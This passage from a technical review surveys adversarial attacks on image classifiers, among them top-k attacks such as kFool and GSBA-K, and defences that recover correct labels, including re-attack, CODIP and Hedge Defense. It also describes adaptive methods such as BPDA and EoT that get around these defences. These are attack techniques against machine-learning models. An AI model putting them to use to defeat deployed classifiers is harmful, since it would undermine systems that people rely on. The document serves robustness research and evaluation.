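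The perturbation size also depends on which labels the attacker targets. For k = 5, distillation needed an average L2 size of 0.65 when the targets were the five wrong labels that the model already ranked highest, and 1.47 when they were the five it ranked lowest. An attacker who only wants to remove the correct label can choose the easier targets. The sizes for random targets therefore overstate the perturbation needed to push the correct label out of a candidate set, and the failed attacks at k = 20 don't show that a set of 20 is safe.

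#### kFool, a top-k version of DeepFool

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, extended DeepFool to push the correct label y below any k other labels. DeepFool heads for one boundary, which can take the image further from the others. Their method, kFool, looks for a direction that approaches k boundaries at once:

1. Take the k wrong labels with the highest logits.
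2. For each such label i, compute the distance to its boundary with y, treating the boundary as flat: dᵢ = (z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇zᵢ − ∇z_y‖. Also compute uᵢ, the direction towards that boundary, as a vector of length 1.
3. Add the directions to get u = Σ uᵢ, and move the image by (|Σ dᵢ| / ‖u‖²) · u.
4. Repeat until y is no longer in the top k.

Suppose k = 2 and the two boundaries are at right angles, at distances of 0.2 and 0.3. The first step moves the image 0.25 towards each boundary, a total length of about 0.35. This crosses the nearer boundary but not the farther one. Crossing both would take a perturbation of at least 0.36, while DeepFool would cross the nearer one with a perturbation of only 0.2.

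In an exactly linear model, the formula would stall after this step because the image is 0.05 past one boundary and 0.05 short of the other. The signed distances cancel, so the next step has zero length. Real boundaries curve, however, and kFool rarely failed in practice. When Tursynbek and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet ResNet-18 with k set to 20, it pushed the correct label out of the top k on 99.6% of images.

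It did much worse at ranks below the one it was set for:

| Attack on ResNet-18 | Correct label pushed out of the top 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.0% |
| kFool, k = 5 | 0.0% |
| kFool, k = 10 | 5.3% |
| kFool, k = 15 | 30.1% |
| kFool, k = 20 | 99.6% |
| FGSM, with a budget that changes the first label on 89.2% of images | 32.8% |

The attack's k has to be at least as large as the defence's. A tester who ran a top-5 attack against a defence with 20 candidates would find almost perfect candidate recall and could wrongly conclude that the defence resists top-k attacks.

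kFool's perturbations were a little more than twice as large as DeepFool's. Measured by L2 length relative to the image, they averaged 2.8% on CIFAR-10 with k = 3, against 1.2% for DeepFool, and 0.61% on ImageNet with k = 5, against 0.24%. Tursynbek and colleagues also compared kFool with a top-k Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet. That attack found perturbations about half as large, but took 33.3 seconds per image instead of 0.68.

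kFool also needed larger perturbations to push the correct label out of the top five when the network had been adversarially trained, even if only against attacks on the first label. CODIP and TETRA need adversarially trained classifiers, so the perturbation sizes for ordinary networks probably understate what an attacker would need against these defences.

An attacker may not have to compute a new perturbation for each image. Tursynbek and colleagues combined kFool steps from 10,000 images into a single pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. They added it to 40,000 other images, and it pushed the correct label out of the top three on 67.2% to 85.5% of them, depending on the network. Patterns made for one network were less effective on another, where they succeeded on 15.0% to 42.1% of images.

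#### GSBA-K, an attack that uses only the model's scores

Both of the previous attacks need the model's gradients. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, presented a score-based attack, which does not. For an untargeted attack, it tracks

F(x′) = p_v(x′) − p_y(x′)

where y is the correct label and v is the wrong label with the k-th highest confidence among the wrong labels. If F is positive, at least k wrong labels outrank y, so the correct label has left the top k. The attack has three steps:

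1. **Find the boundary.** Starting from the original image, it tries 30 small, smooth noise patterns and measures how much each one changes F. It combines them into an estimate of the direction in which F rises fastest, moves the image that way, and repeats until F is positive. A binary search back towards the original image then finds a point close to the boundary.
2. **Estimate the gradient there.** It tries new noise patterns around that point and weights each one by the resulting value of F.
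3. **Reduce the perturbation.** Guided by this estimate, it searches along a semicircle for another boundary point that is closer to the original image. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it runs out of queries.

Reza and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The table gives the success rates for different limits on L2 size and on the number of queries:

| k | Size 2, 5,000 queries | Size 2, 30,000 queries | Size 1, 30,000 queries | Size 4, 30,000 queries |
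|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 99.3% | 87.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 68.7% | 97.2% | 74.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 62.6% | 93.9% | 67.8% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 92.6% | 61.3% | 99.4% |

A larger k lowers the attack's success rate, but the attacker can recover most of the loss by using more queries or a larger perturbation. The success rate also depends on the search method. With a perturbation size limit of 2 and 30,000 queries, a top-k version of Square Attack succeeded on only 66.8% of images for k = 4.

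For larger k, Reza and colleagues tested 100 images with a size limit of 20. The success rate was 99% for k = 5, 84% for k = 10, 71% for k = 20 and 30% for k = 50. An attack succeeded only if it pushed all k of the original top-k labels out of the top k. Removing only the correct label should be no harder, so these rates probably understate the threat to a candidate set.

Like kFool, GSBA-K tends to demote the correct label only as far as needed to push it out of the top k. In one published example, attacks with k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a photograph of a cicada moved the label "cicada" to second, third, fourth and fifth place. A defence that kept one more candidate than the attacker expected would still have included "cicada", but the attacker could respond by raising k.

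### Choosing k for a defence

Ranking cannot recover a correct label that is not among the candidates, so a defence might keep more candidates. How much this helps depends on the attack. In Zhang and Wu's results, increasing the candidates from 10 to 100 would raise recall from 96.1% to 100% against the longer Carlini–Wagner attack, and from 12.0% to 43.9% against PGD. Even with a tenth of all ImageNet labels as candidates, the defence would miss the correct label on more than half of the PGD images, and it would need ten times as many searches. An adversarially trained network might rank the correct label higher, but that has to be measured for each network.

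In their main tests of CODIP's top-k version, Blau and colleagues used AutoAttack, which is designed to make the first label wrong, not specifically to push the correct one out of the candidate set. In an appendix, they discuss a test with a designated top-k attack from a 2022 paper by Chaoning Zhang and colleagues, which is different from Zekun Zhang and Wu's ordered attack. If candidate recall stays high in such a test while final accuracy falls, the problem is the ranking, and adding candidates won't fix it.

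Keeping the correct label in the set is not enough, because an attacker can aim at the ranking instead. A larger k can make this easier, as in the earlier linear example of ranking by distance, where the logits were 2.0 for the excluded label a, 1.8 for the correct label t and 0.5 for another wrong label o. Suppose the attacker can lower t's logit without changing anything else:

| Labels kept | Candidates after excluding a | What the attacker must do | Required drop in t's logit |
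|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | t | push t below o, so that o takes its place | more than 1.3 |
| Top 3 | t and o | make t's boundary further away than o's | more than 0.1 |

With o in the set, t's distance only has to grow from 0.2 to more than 0.3. Adding this one candidate therefore makes the required drop thirteen times smaller, even though the correct label stays in second place.

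## What recovery experiments with fixed attacks found

Most published recovery rates come from fixed attacks. The experimenters attack the base classifier, save the altered images and then run the defence on them, so the defence can't influence the attack. This measures how often a defence can undo existing attacks, but not how well it would do against an attacker who knows about it, because that attacker would choose different images.

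### Masking the evidence for the wrong label

The 2017 masking experiment was an early test of this kind. Its masks were originally a way to explain predictions. For each image, an optimiser searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, removes most of the network's confidence in a label. On an attacked image, blurring that region hides whatever supports the wrong label.

The researchers computed masks for 5,000 images altered by a gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, apparently using GoogLeNet, their default ImageNet network. After masking, the label that the network had given the clean image ranked first 40.64% of the time and was always in the top five. The dataset's own label ranked first less often (37.32%), presumably because the network had misclassified some of the clean images.

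The top-five result is hard to attribute to the mask without knowing how many correct labels were already in the top five before masking. Zhang and Wu found 37.8% of correct labels in the top five after an FGSM attack on a different network, so masking probably helped.

### Guessing the original label from the wrong one

If an attack usually makes a classifier label photographs of cats as "dog", then "dog" is a clue that the original label was "cat". In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) tested how well such patterns can be used to recover original labels. Their method, PRAC, uses only the wrong label and not the attacked image.

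PRAC first needs a set of images attacked in the same way. It groups them by the wrong label j that each one received, and averages the confidences that the network had assigned to the clean versions:

p̄ⱼ(i) = [1/C + Σ pᵢ(x)] / (1 + nⱼ)

The sum runs over the nⱼ images that the attack made the network classify as j, and C is the number of labels. The term 1/C acts like one extra image for which the network gives every label the same probability. When the network assigns label j to a new attacked image, PRAC returns the label i with the highest average.

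The first test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a small network that labelled 97.35% of clean test images correctly. After learning the patterns of an untargeted FGSM attack from the training images, PRAC returned the original prediction for 40.15% of the 10,000 test images. Random guessing among the other nine digits would be right 11.1% of the time.

A harder test used Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Li and colleagues learned the patterns from half of its 36,500 validation images and tested PRAC on the other half. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50.

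| Attack | PRAC's first guess is the original prediction | Original prediction in PRAC's top five | True label in PRAC's top five | True label in the network's own top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 18.68% | 44.48% | 36.48% | 82.59% |
| Untargeted FGSM | 16.30% | 37.70% | 32.82% | 64.06% |
| FGSM towards the least likely label | 6.04% | 18.22% | 15.42% | 0.70% |
| FGSM towards a random label | 0.31% | 1.37% | 1.34% | 9.30% |

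DeepFool was the most predictable attack. Its wrong label was one of the network's second to fifth choices for the clean image in 92.10% of cases, compared with 73.87% for untargeted FGSM. When the attacker picked the target at random, PRAC did no better than chance, which is about 0.27% for one guess and 1.37% for five. An attacker can therefore defeat this kind of recovery by choosing targets at random.

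Requiring higher confidence in the wrong labels also helped the attacker. The untargeted FGSM attack on AlexNet, another network, produced wrong labels with an average confidence of 0.48. When Li and colleagues required more than 0.9, the success rate of PRAC's first guess fell from 15.80% to 8.29%. They suggest that the attack could not reach such high confidence with its usual wrong labels and so produced less predictable ones.

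The last two columns are the most useful for a candidate-label defence. Against DeepFool, the network's top five contained the true label more than twice as often as PRAC's five guesses. The reverse was true for FGSM aimed at the least likely label, which almost always pushed the true label out of the top five. A defender who knew this attack was in use could get better candidates from its past results than from the network's ranked list.

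These columns are not recovery rates, because Li and colleagues did not restrict the test to images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The ResNet-50 labelled only 54.25% of the clean images correctly. It also labelled 42.54% of the DeepFool images correctly, so many of those attacks probably failed.

### Recovery by re-attack

PRAC needs examples of the attack it is meant to reverse. Morimoto and colleagues' re-attack needs no such examples because it simply lowers confidence in the current label until the label changes. They tested it against many more attacks than were used to test PRAC.

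#### Untargeted attacks

The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with VGG-19 as the ImageNet network. Besides FGSM, BIM (the basic iterative method), DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, there were three attacks that work differently:

- JSMA, the attack by Papernot and colleagues, makes large changes to a small number of pixels.
- LocalSearch is a score-based attack that changes a few pixels at a time and keeps the change that most lowers confidence in the original label.
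- HopSkipJump is a decision-based attack that estimates the direction of the decision boundary from labels alone, and uses a binary search to move closer to the original image.

Morimoto and colleagues ran all seven attacks with the default settings of the Foolbox attack library. The table gives the recovery rate for the FGSM version of the re-attack, measured on 1,000 successfully attacked images for each combination of dataset and attack.

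| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 100% | 99.1% |
| DeepFool | 97.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| LocalSearch | 93.8% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The BIM and DeepFool versions did about as well. Across all 63 combinations of dataset, attack and re-attack, recovery rates ranged from 91.1% to 100%. The choice of re-attack made the most difference for DeepFool images on MNIST, where re-attacking with DeepFool gave the lowest recovery rate, 94.4%.

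The maximum size of the re-attack also had little effect on the results. On CIFAR-10, limits from 0.01 to 10 gave almost the same recovery rates. With a limit of 0.001, recovery of LocalSearch images fell to 76.2%, because some of them lay too far from the boundary for so small a change to move them across it.

Most of the other images lay extremely close to the boundary. The next table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10 with the BIM re-attacks that reversed them. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the re-attack and the exact reverse of the attack. A value of 1 means the re-attack moved the image straight back towards the original, and 0 means it moved at a right angle to that direction.

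| Attack | L2 size of the attack | L2 size of the re-attack | Similarity to the reverse of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0046 | 0.451 |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0008 | 0.833 |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0047 | 0.479 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.157 | 0.0005 | 0.568 |
| JSMA | 0.724 | 0.0064 | 0.045 |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0305 | 0.001 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.468 | 0.0001 | 0.208 |

On average, the re-attack was at most about 2.4% as long as the original attack. The results for gradient-based attacks fit the theory that a re-attack partly retraces the attacker's path, but those for LocalSearch do not. Re-attacks on LocalSearch images pointed in a direction unrelated to the original attack and still recovered 91.1% of the labels. Morimoto and colleagues' explanation is that such an image can sit in a small pocket of the wrong label that extends into the region of the correct one, so many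 directions lead back to the correct label.

The 99.1% recovery rate for BIM can't be assumed to hold for PGD with a fixed budget. The two algorithms are nearly the same, but their perturbations differed greatly in size. BIM's had an average L2 size of 0.235 on ImageNet, while PGD's averaged 14.2, about 60 times as much, in Zhang and Wu's targeted tests on another ImageNet network.

Clean images usually lie much further from the decision boundary than attacked ones, so a small enough re-attack could change the labels of attacked images and leave clean ones alone. Morimoto and Ono tried this on every input, without a detector, in *A Preliminary Study on Rectification of Adversarial Examples by Slight Re-attacks*. They report that it kept the labels of clean images and corrected those of attacked ones. An attacker could presumably get around it by moving each image slightly further past the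 boundary.

#### Targeted attacks on lower-ranked labels

An untargeted attack tends to end in a label that the network already considered plausible. To make recovery harder, Morimoto and colleagues aimed five of the attacks at the labels that the network had ranked second, third, fourth and fifth for the clean image. These are the ImageNet recovery rates for the FGSM re-attack:

| Attack | Target ranked 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
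|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| JSMA | 99.7% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 85.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 72.8% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 51.7% |
| FGSM | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |

Recovery rates fall from left to right in every row, but by far the most steeply for FGSM, the simplest of the five attacks. On CIFAR-10, recovery of FGSM images fell from 95.7% for the second-ranked target to 12.2% for the fifth. At that point the re-attack was barely better than replacing the wrong label at random, which would have been right 11.1% of the time.

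FGSM moves the image in a straight line until it reaches the target label, and the lower-ranked labels were much further away. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 1.06 for the second-ranked target to 9.18 for the fifth. An L2 size of 9.18 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 42/255, far more than the usual budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the average for the fifth-ranked target was 23.6, or about 16/255 per value. The paper shows one such example in which the re-attack failed although the perturbation was hard to see.

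BIM reached the same fifth-ranked ImageNet labels with an average perturbation size of only 0.33, and the re-attack recovered 89.1% of those images. So targeting a low-ranked label is not enough to defeat the method. Distance appears to matter more, and an attacker can deliberately increase it.

HopSkipJump's results are harder to interpret. Its ImageNet perturbations were very large even without a target, averaging 23.1, but the re-attack still recovered 99.7% of those images. When the attack targeted the second-ranked class, the perturbations averaged 40.0 and recovery fell to 72.8%. The targeted version started from a random image of the target class. If the search ended early, the result could still have contained much of that image, and the target label would then be partly correct.

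#### Two ways in which a re-attack fails

Morimoto and colleagues describe two situations in which the label changes but the new label is still wrong.

In one case, the regions of the wrong label and the correct label do not touch along the re-attack's path. Suppose an attack has changed the label of a cat image to "truck", and the region for "dog" lies between "truck" and "cat". The re-attack moves the image out of "truck" and stops at "dog", because its only stopping rule is that the label has changed. It might have reached "cat" if it had continued, but it cannot detect that "dog" is also wrong.

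In the other, the regions of the wrong and correct labels touch, but the re-attack moves towards a different label's region. It follows whichever direction lowers confidence in "truck", which may lead to "dog" even though "cat" is just as close. The third label in the earlier linear example could divert a re-attack in this way.

They illustrate both situations with t-SNE plots of CIFAR-10 images that FGSM had moved to the fifth-ranked label. t-SNE arranges high-dimensional data on a flat map, keeping similar points together where possible, but it distorts distances, so two regions that look separate on the map may touch in the original space. The plots are therefore weak evidence about which kind of failure occurred, although the high failure rate is clear.

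A defence that compares several candidates might avoid the first kind of failure, since it would measure the distance to "cat" as well as to "dog". It would still return "dog" if "dog" were closer.

#### Comparisons with other recovery methods

*Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques* (Kao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest earlier method, which uses two explanation techniques to correct attacked images. The method finds the regions that matter most to the prediction and alters or removes them, much as the 2017 masks did. On CIFAR-10, its recovery rate was 58.1% for FGSM, 61.6% and 72.9% for two versions of BIM, and 93.6% for Carlini–Wagner. The re-attack recovered at least 99.0% against each attack.

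Four simpler image transformations did worse. On CIFAR-10, the best of them was a network trained to remove noise, which recovered between 44.6% and 73.1%. JPEG compression recovered no more than 40.4%.

Morimoto and colleagues copied all these competing results from the earlier paper and could not obtain its test images or trained weights. The comparison is therefore rough, though most of the gaps look too large for differences in images or weights to explain.

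They ran the other comparison themselves. It adapts RS&V, a defence for text classifiers that replaces words with synonyms and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. For images, they replaced the synonyms with random noise, made 25 noisy copies of each attacked image and returned the most common label. With noise of L2 size 1.0, the recovery rates were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, re-attack | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, re-attack |
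|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.0% | 99.2% | 76.1% | 92.6% |
| BIM | 79.7% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| DeepFool | 69.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 81.8% | 100% | 88.6% | 99.4% |
| JSMA | 58.9% | 99.4% | 70.1% | 99.9% |
| LocalSearch | 17.0% | 91.1% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 68.3% | 100% | 77.2% | 99.7% |

The re-attack did better than noise on every attack and needed no tuning. The results with noise were sensitive to its size. Increasing the size to 10.0 improved some ImageNet results, but on CIFAR-10, noise of that size recovered no more than 15.2% of the images for any attack.

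On ImageNet, however, random noise recovered 98.8% of BIM images, almost as many as the re-attack did. Noise should move an image on a flat boundary to the correct side only about half the time. The much higher rate suggests that the region with the correct label surrounded these images on most sides, so nearly any disturbance would have restored the label. Much of the re-attack's success against BIM may therefore come from how fragile the attacked images were.

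The clearest evidence that the re-attack's direction matters comes from images attacked with LocalSearch, because noise of any size recovered at most 42.1% of them on any dataset. None of the comparisons includes the simple rule of returning the network's second-ranked label.

#### With a detector

The rates so far apply only when every input is a successful attack. Morimoto and colleagues also tested the re-attack after a detector called A²D, short for "attack as defense". A²D attacks each input, measures how much effort it takes to change the label, and flags the input if the label changes unusually easily.

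The test used other networks and four attacks (FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner), with settings from the detector's original paper. The table gives some FGSM re-attack results, averaged over the four attacks.

| Dataset | Attack that the detector uses | Attacked images detected | Attacked images labelled correctly | Clean images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA | 99.9% | 97.8% | 88.1% |
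| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 95.3% | 89.9% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 77.5% | 74.1% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 99.3% | 98.0% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 96.8% | 95.5% | 88.6% |

In most rows, the detector causes more errors on clean images than the recovery step causes on attacked ones. Each clean image that the detector wrongly flags becomes an error. On ImageNet, this was 11% to 14% of clean images, depending on the detector. A detector that flags fewer images reduces these errors, but on CIFAR-10 it also missed more than a fifth of the attacked images.

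Recovery was weaker for FGSM on CIFAR-10 than the averages suggest. With BIM as its internal attack, the detector caught 81.2% of the FGSM images, but the system labelled only 63.2% correctly. The re-attack therefore corrected about 78% of the FGSM images that reached it, compared with 99.2% in the main test. The networks and attack settings both differed between the two tests, so the cause is uncertain. The near-perfect recovery rate did not hold when the set-up changed, even though nobody had designed the new attack to defeat recovery.

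#### Speech

In the last test, Morimoto and colleagues applied the re-attack to a network that recognises ten spoken commands. They selected 1,000 recordings from Google Speech Commands, 100 per command, and again kept only those on which the attack had succeeded. Recovery rates ranged from 97.9% to 100% for FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA. The researchers left out LocalSearch because it fooled the network on only 0.3% of recordings.

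The test supports the claim that the method does not depend on the type of data, since it used the same settings as the image experiments. But it included neither black-box nor targeted attacks, which the method handled worst on images.

### CODIP and TETRA

Blau and colleagues measured accuracy on whole test sets, including images the classifier got wrong without any attack. They ran AutoAttack on adversarially trained base classifiers and gave the resulting images to CODIP, which ranks candidate labels by how far it must change the image to reach each one. Most of AutoAttack's component attacks do not search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the correct labels are probably harder to recover from these images than from most of Morimoto and colleagues' images.

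#### ImageNet with 20 candidates

The first two rows are for a ResNet-50 trained to resist L2 perturbations of up to 3.0, and the last two are for one trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. Each test used all 50,000 validation images, according to Blau and colleagues' earlier paper on TETRA, which reports the same figures.

| Training budget | Defence | Clean | L-infinity 4/255 | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 3.0 | L2 6.0 |
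|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 3.0 | None | 57.90% | 24.82% | 5.26% | 30.85% | 10.35% |
| L2 3.0 | CODIP, top 20 | 51.51% | 40.64% | 22.10% | 45.75% | 34.0% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | None | 62.42% | 28.96% | 8.12% | 7.06% | 0.39% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | CODIP, top 20 | 55.75% | 40.45% | 17.97% | 18.03% | 4.42% |

For the first network, CODIP raised accuracy under the 4/255 attack by 15.8 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points. It would therefore reduce total mistakes only if more than about 29% of inputs were attacks of this kind.

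The gain was larger, 23.7 points, for the L2 attack with a budget of 6.0, twice the budget the network had been trained to resist. Blau and colleagues emphasise such results because a real attacker need not respect the limits used in training. The second network, however, still had only 4.42% accuracy against that L2 attack.

Under PGD, the first network kept the correct label in its top 20 for about 60% of images. If it did about as well under AutoAttack with the L2 budget of 3.0, where final accuracy was 45.75%, then CODIP ranked the correct label first about three-quarters of the time when it was among the 20 candidates. Missing labels would then account for failures on roughly 40% of images, and bad rankings for failures on roughly 14%.

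#### CIFAR-100 with 10 or 100 candidates

CIFAR-100 has few enough labels to run the full method. The table compares the full method with the top-10 version and with DRQ, which ranks labels by their lowest nearby confidence. The network is a Wide ResNet trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L-infinity 16/255 | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
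| None | 62.40% | 32.06% | 12.47% | 38.32% | 18.86% |
| DRQ | 61.32% | 38.22% | 19.41% | 44.58% | 26.78% |
| CODIP, all 100 labels | 55.18% | 37.61% | 19.72% | 45.86% | 32.79% |
| CODIP, top 10 | 57.95% | 38.73% | 19.87% | 47.56% | 33.01% |

Keeping only the top 10 of the 100 labels improved every figure on the smaller network, including clean accuracy. On the larger network, the top-10 version did better on clean images and against two of the four attacks, and slightly worse against the other two. Across both networks and all four attacks, the top-10 and 100-label versions differed by about two-thirds of a point on average. Blau and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering the labels mainly saves time and does not explain CODIP's gains.

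CODIP's advantage over DRQ depends on the attack. Under the attack the network was trained to resist, CODIP's top-10 version led DRQ by only half a point, while its clean accuracy was more than three points lower. Under the L2 attack with a budget of 1.0, it led by more than six points.

#### Smaller gains under black-box attacks

Blau and colleagues also tested three transfer attacks on ImageNet, MI-FGSM and the newer Admix and L2T, which were designed to transfer well between models. They computed the attacks on a group of substitute models with a budget of 16/255. The base classifiers were two adversarially trained Wide ResNets. Their clean accuracy was about 90%, well above that of the same kinds of network on the full validation set, because this test used a different selection of images.

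| Training budget | Defence | Clean | MI-FGSM | Admix | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 3.0 | None | 89.4% | 79.7% | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| L2 3.0 | CODIP | 87.8% | 80.6% | 76.4% | 74.3% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | None | 91.1% | 83.4% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | CODIP | 91.0% | 84.7% | 80.0% | 78.3% |

The gains against the transfer attacks were only between 0.9 and 2.2 points, partly because these attacks did less damage. But CODIP also restored a smaller share of the lost accuracy, between 7% and 17%, compared with 48% in the 4/255 AutoAttack test on the first ResNet-50.

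One possible explanation is that a transfer attack doesn't use the base classifier's gradients, so the images that fool the classifier need not lie just past its decision boundary. For the L2-trained network, the loss on clean images was also larger than the gain under two of the three attacks.

### The case for testing a weaker attacker

Blau and colleagues attacked only the base classifier for computational reasons, whereas Morimoto and colleagues defend this weaker attacker as realistic. Like Alfarra and colleagues, they point out that online AI services often keep their models secret, so attackers must use black-box methods. Defenders then mainly need to reverse black-box attacks. The re-attack recovered at least 91.1% of the untargeted LocalSearch and HopSkipJump images.

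Keeping the defence secret does limit the attacker, but it doesn't reproduce the experiment by Morimoto and colleagues, who let HopSkipJump query the undefended base classifier. An attacker querying a real service would receive labels from the defended system, and the attack would keep searching until that system made a mistake, even if the attacker didn't know about the defence. Their results apply more directly to someone who prepares images on an undefended copy of the model. For an attacker who has only substitute models, the closer match is Blau and colleagues' transfer tests, where CODIP's gains were small.

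They also argue that recovery doesn't have to stop every attack by itself, because it only has to supply labels for inputs that a detector would otherwise discard, such as the tampered stop sign.

That argument is strongest when the detector and the recovery step have different weaknesses. But A²D and the re-attack both rely on attacked images lying close to the decision boundary. An attacker who pushes an image further past the boundary makes the detector less likely to flag it, and the re-attack less likely to return the correct label if it is flagged.

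## Attacking the whole defence, and how robustness gets overstated

Most of the recovery experiments so far computed an attack on the base classifier alone, then ran the defence on the saved images. This is a transfer attack, even though the base classifier is part of the defended system. An adaptive attack searches for inputs that the whole defended system mislabels. In several published cases, defences that helped against transfer attacks gave no benefit against adaptive ones.

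### Why a transfer attack can miss

As before, f(x) is the base classifier's label and D(x) is the defended system's. A transfer attack looks for an image x′ with f(x′) ≠ y and then checks whether D(x′) is also wrong. Robust accuracy depends on whether any x′ within the budget makes D wrong, including any that f labels correctly.

Suppose images lie on a line, with a clean photograph of a cat at 0, and the attacker can move the photograph by at most 1 in either direction. The base classifier returns "cat" between −1.2 and 0.8 and "dog" everywhere else. The defence moves every input 0.3 to the left before classifying it, so the defended system returns "cat" between −0.9 and 1.1.

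| Position | Base classifier | Defended system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | cat | cat |
| 0.85 | dog | cat |
| −0.95 | cat | dog |

An attack on the base classifier can only end between 0.8 and 1, and the defence corrects every image in that range, so its recovery rate is 100%. But moving the photograph to −0.95 fools the defended system, so neither system is robust on this image. Real defences choose a different perturbation for each input, but a defence that moves some images back across a boundary can still move others to the wrong side.

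The result of a transfer test also depends on which attack the tester transfers. Wu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training, then applied either random noise or Hedge Defense, which perturbs the input to raise the summed loss of all labels. These are some of the accuracies they measured:

| Attack on the base classifier | No defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
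|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 91.32% | 91.50% |
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% | 84.29% |
| RayS | 0.04% | 79.15% | 79.43% |
| DeepFool | 0.83% | 74.57% | 74.71% |
| Square Attack | 0.39% | 56.41% | 56.37% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.00% | 15.97% | 15.66% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A test with FAB alone would suggest that random noise makes an ordinary network highly robust. FAB and DeepFool search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and RayS and Square Attack tend to stop once they succeed, so all four leave images close to the decision boundary. PGD pushes images further past the boundary, and neither defence recovered any correct labels against it. When Wu and colleagues counted an image as correct only if it survived all nine of their attacks, accuracy was 0.00% with and without the defence.

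On the strongest adversarially trained network tested, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. Under the worst of the nine attacks, the gain was less than half as large, from 66.15% to 68.61%, even though all of these attacks targeted the base classifier rather than the whole defence.

### Tools for attacking the whole system

#### Gradients through the defence

Suppose a defence adds a perturbation g(x) to its input and passes the result to the base classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker needs is

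∇ₓ L(x + g(x), y) = (I + J)ᵀ v

where v is the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image x + g(x), I is the identity matrix, and J contains the derivatives of g with respect to x. If the defence finds g(x) with gradient steps of its own, J involves second derivatives from every step. The attacker has to keep all the steps in memory, and over a long sequence the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. Some operations, such as rounding or selecting the top k labels, have no useful derivative at all.

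#### BPDA

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence in the forward pass but uses a simpler function when computing the gradient. Attackers usually treat g(x) as a constant, which sets J to zero. They then compute the gradient at the perturbed image and use it to change the original image.

Treating the defensive perturbation as constant is a good local approximation for Hedge Defense, because its steps use only the sign of each gradient value and a tiny change to the input usually flips no signs. Larger changes do flip signs, so the attacker reruns the defence after every step.

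BPDA can lower a defence's measured accuracy much further than a transfer attack does. One defence, closed-loop control, adds corrections to a network's internal activations at prediction time. When Croce and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on the base classifier and transferred the images to the defended network, its accuracy was 34.5%. The same 20 steps with BPDA reduced it to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

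Treating g(x) as a constant isn't always the best approximation. Another defence, SOAP, repeatedly adjusts the image until two altered copies of it produce similar outputs. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate images instead of using only the last one, which steered the whole sequence towards a wrong label. Accuracy fell to 3.7%, compared with the 51.02% SOAP's developers had reported.

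A tester can also use BPDA where the exact gradient would work better. ADP, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, had a robust accuracy of 69.71% in its original paper's strongest test, which used BPDA. Every step of ADP is differentiable, so Croce and colleagues computed the exact gradient, averaged it over many random draws, and measured 33.7%.

#### Averaging over randomness

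Some defences add random noise or start their search from a random point. A gradient computed from one draw may then be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over m draws r₁ to r_m:

(1/m) Σ ∇ₓ L(D(x, rᵢ), y)

Here L is the loss of the defended system's output for a given draw. Croce and colleagues used 4 draws for Hedge Defense, 16 for another defence and 200 for ADP. More draws give a steadier gradient but require more computation.

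Fixing the random seed also shows how much of a defence's robustness comes from randomness. The defence that needed 16 draws had 58.4% accuracy under attack with randomness and 56.4% with a fixed seed.

#### Cheaper copies and decision-based attacks

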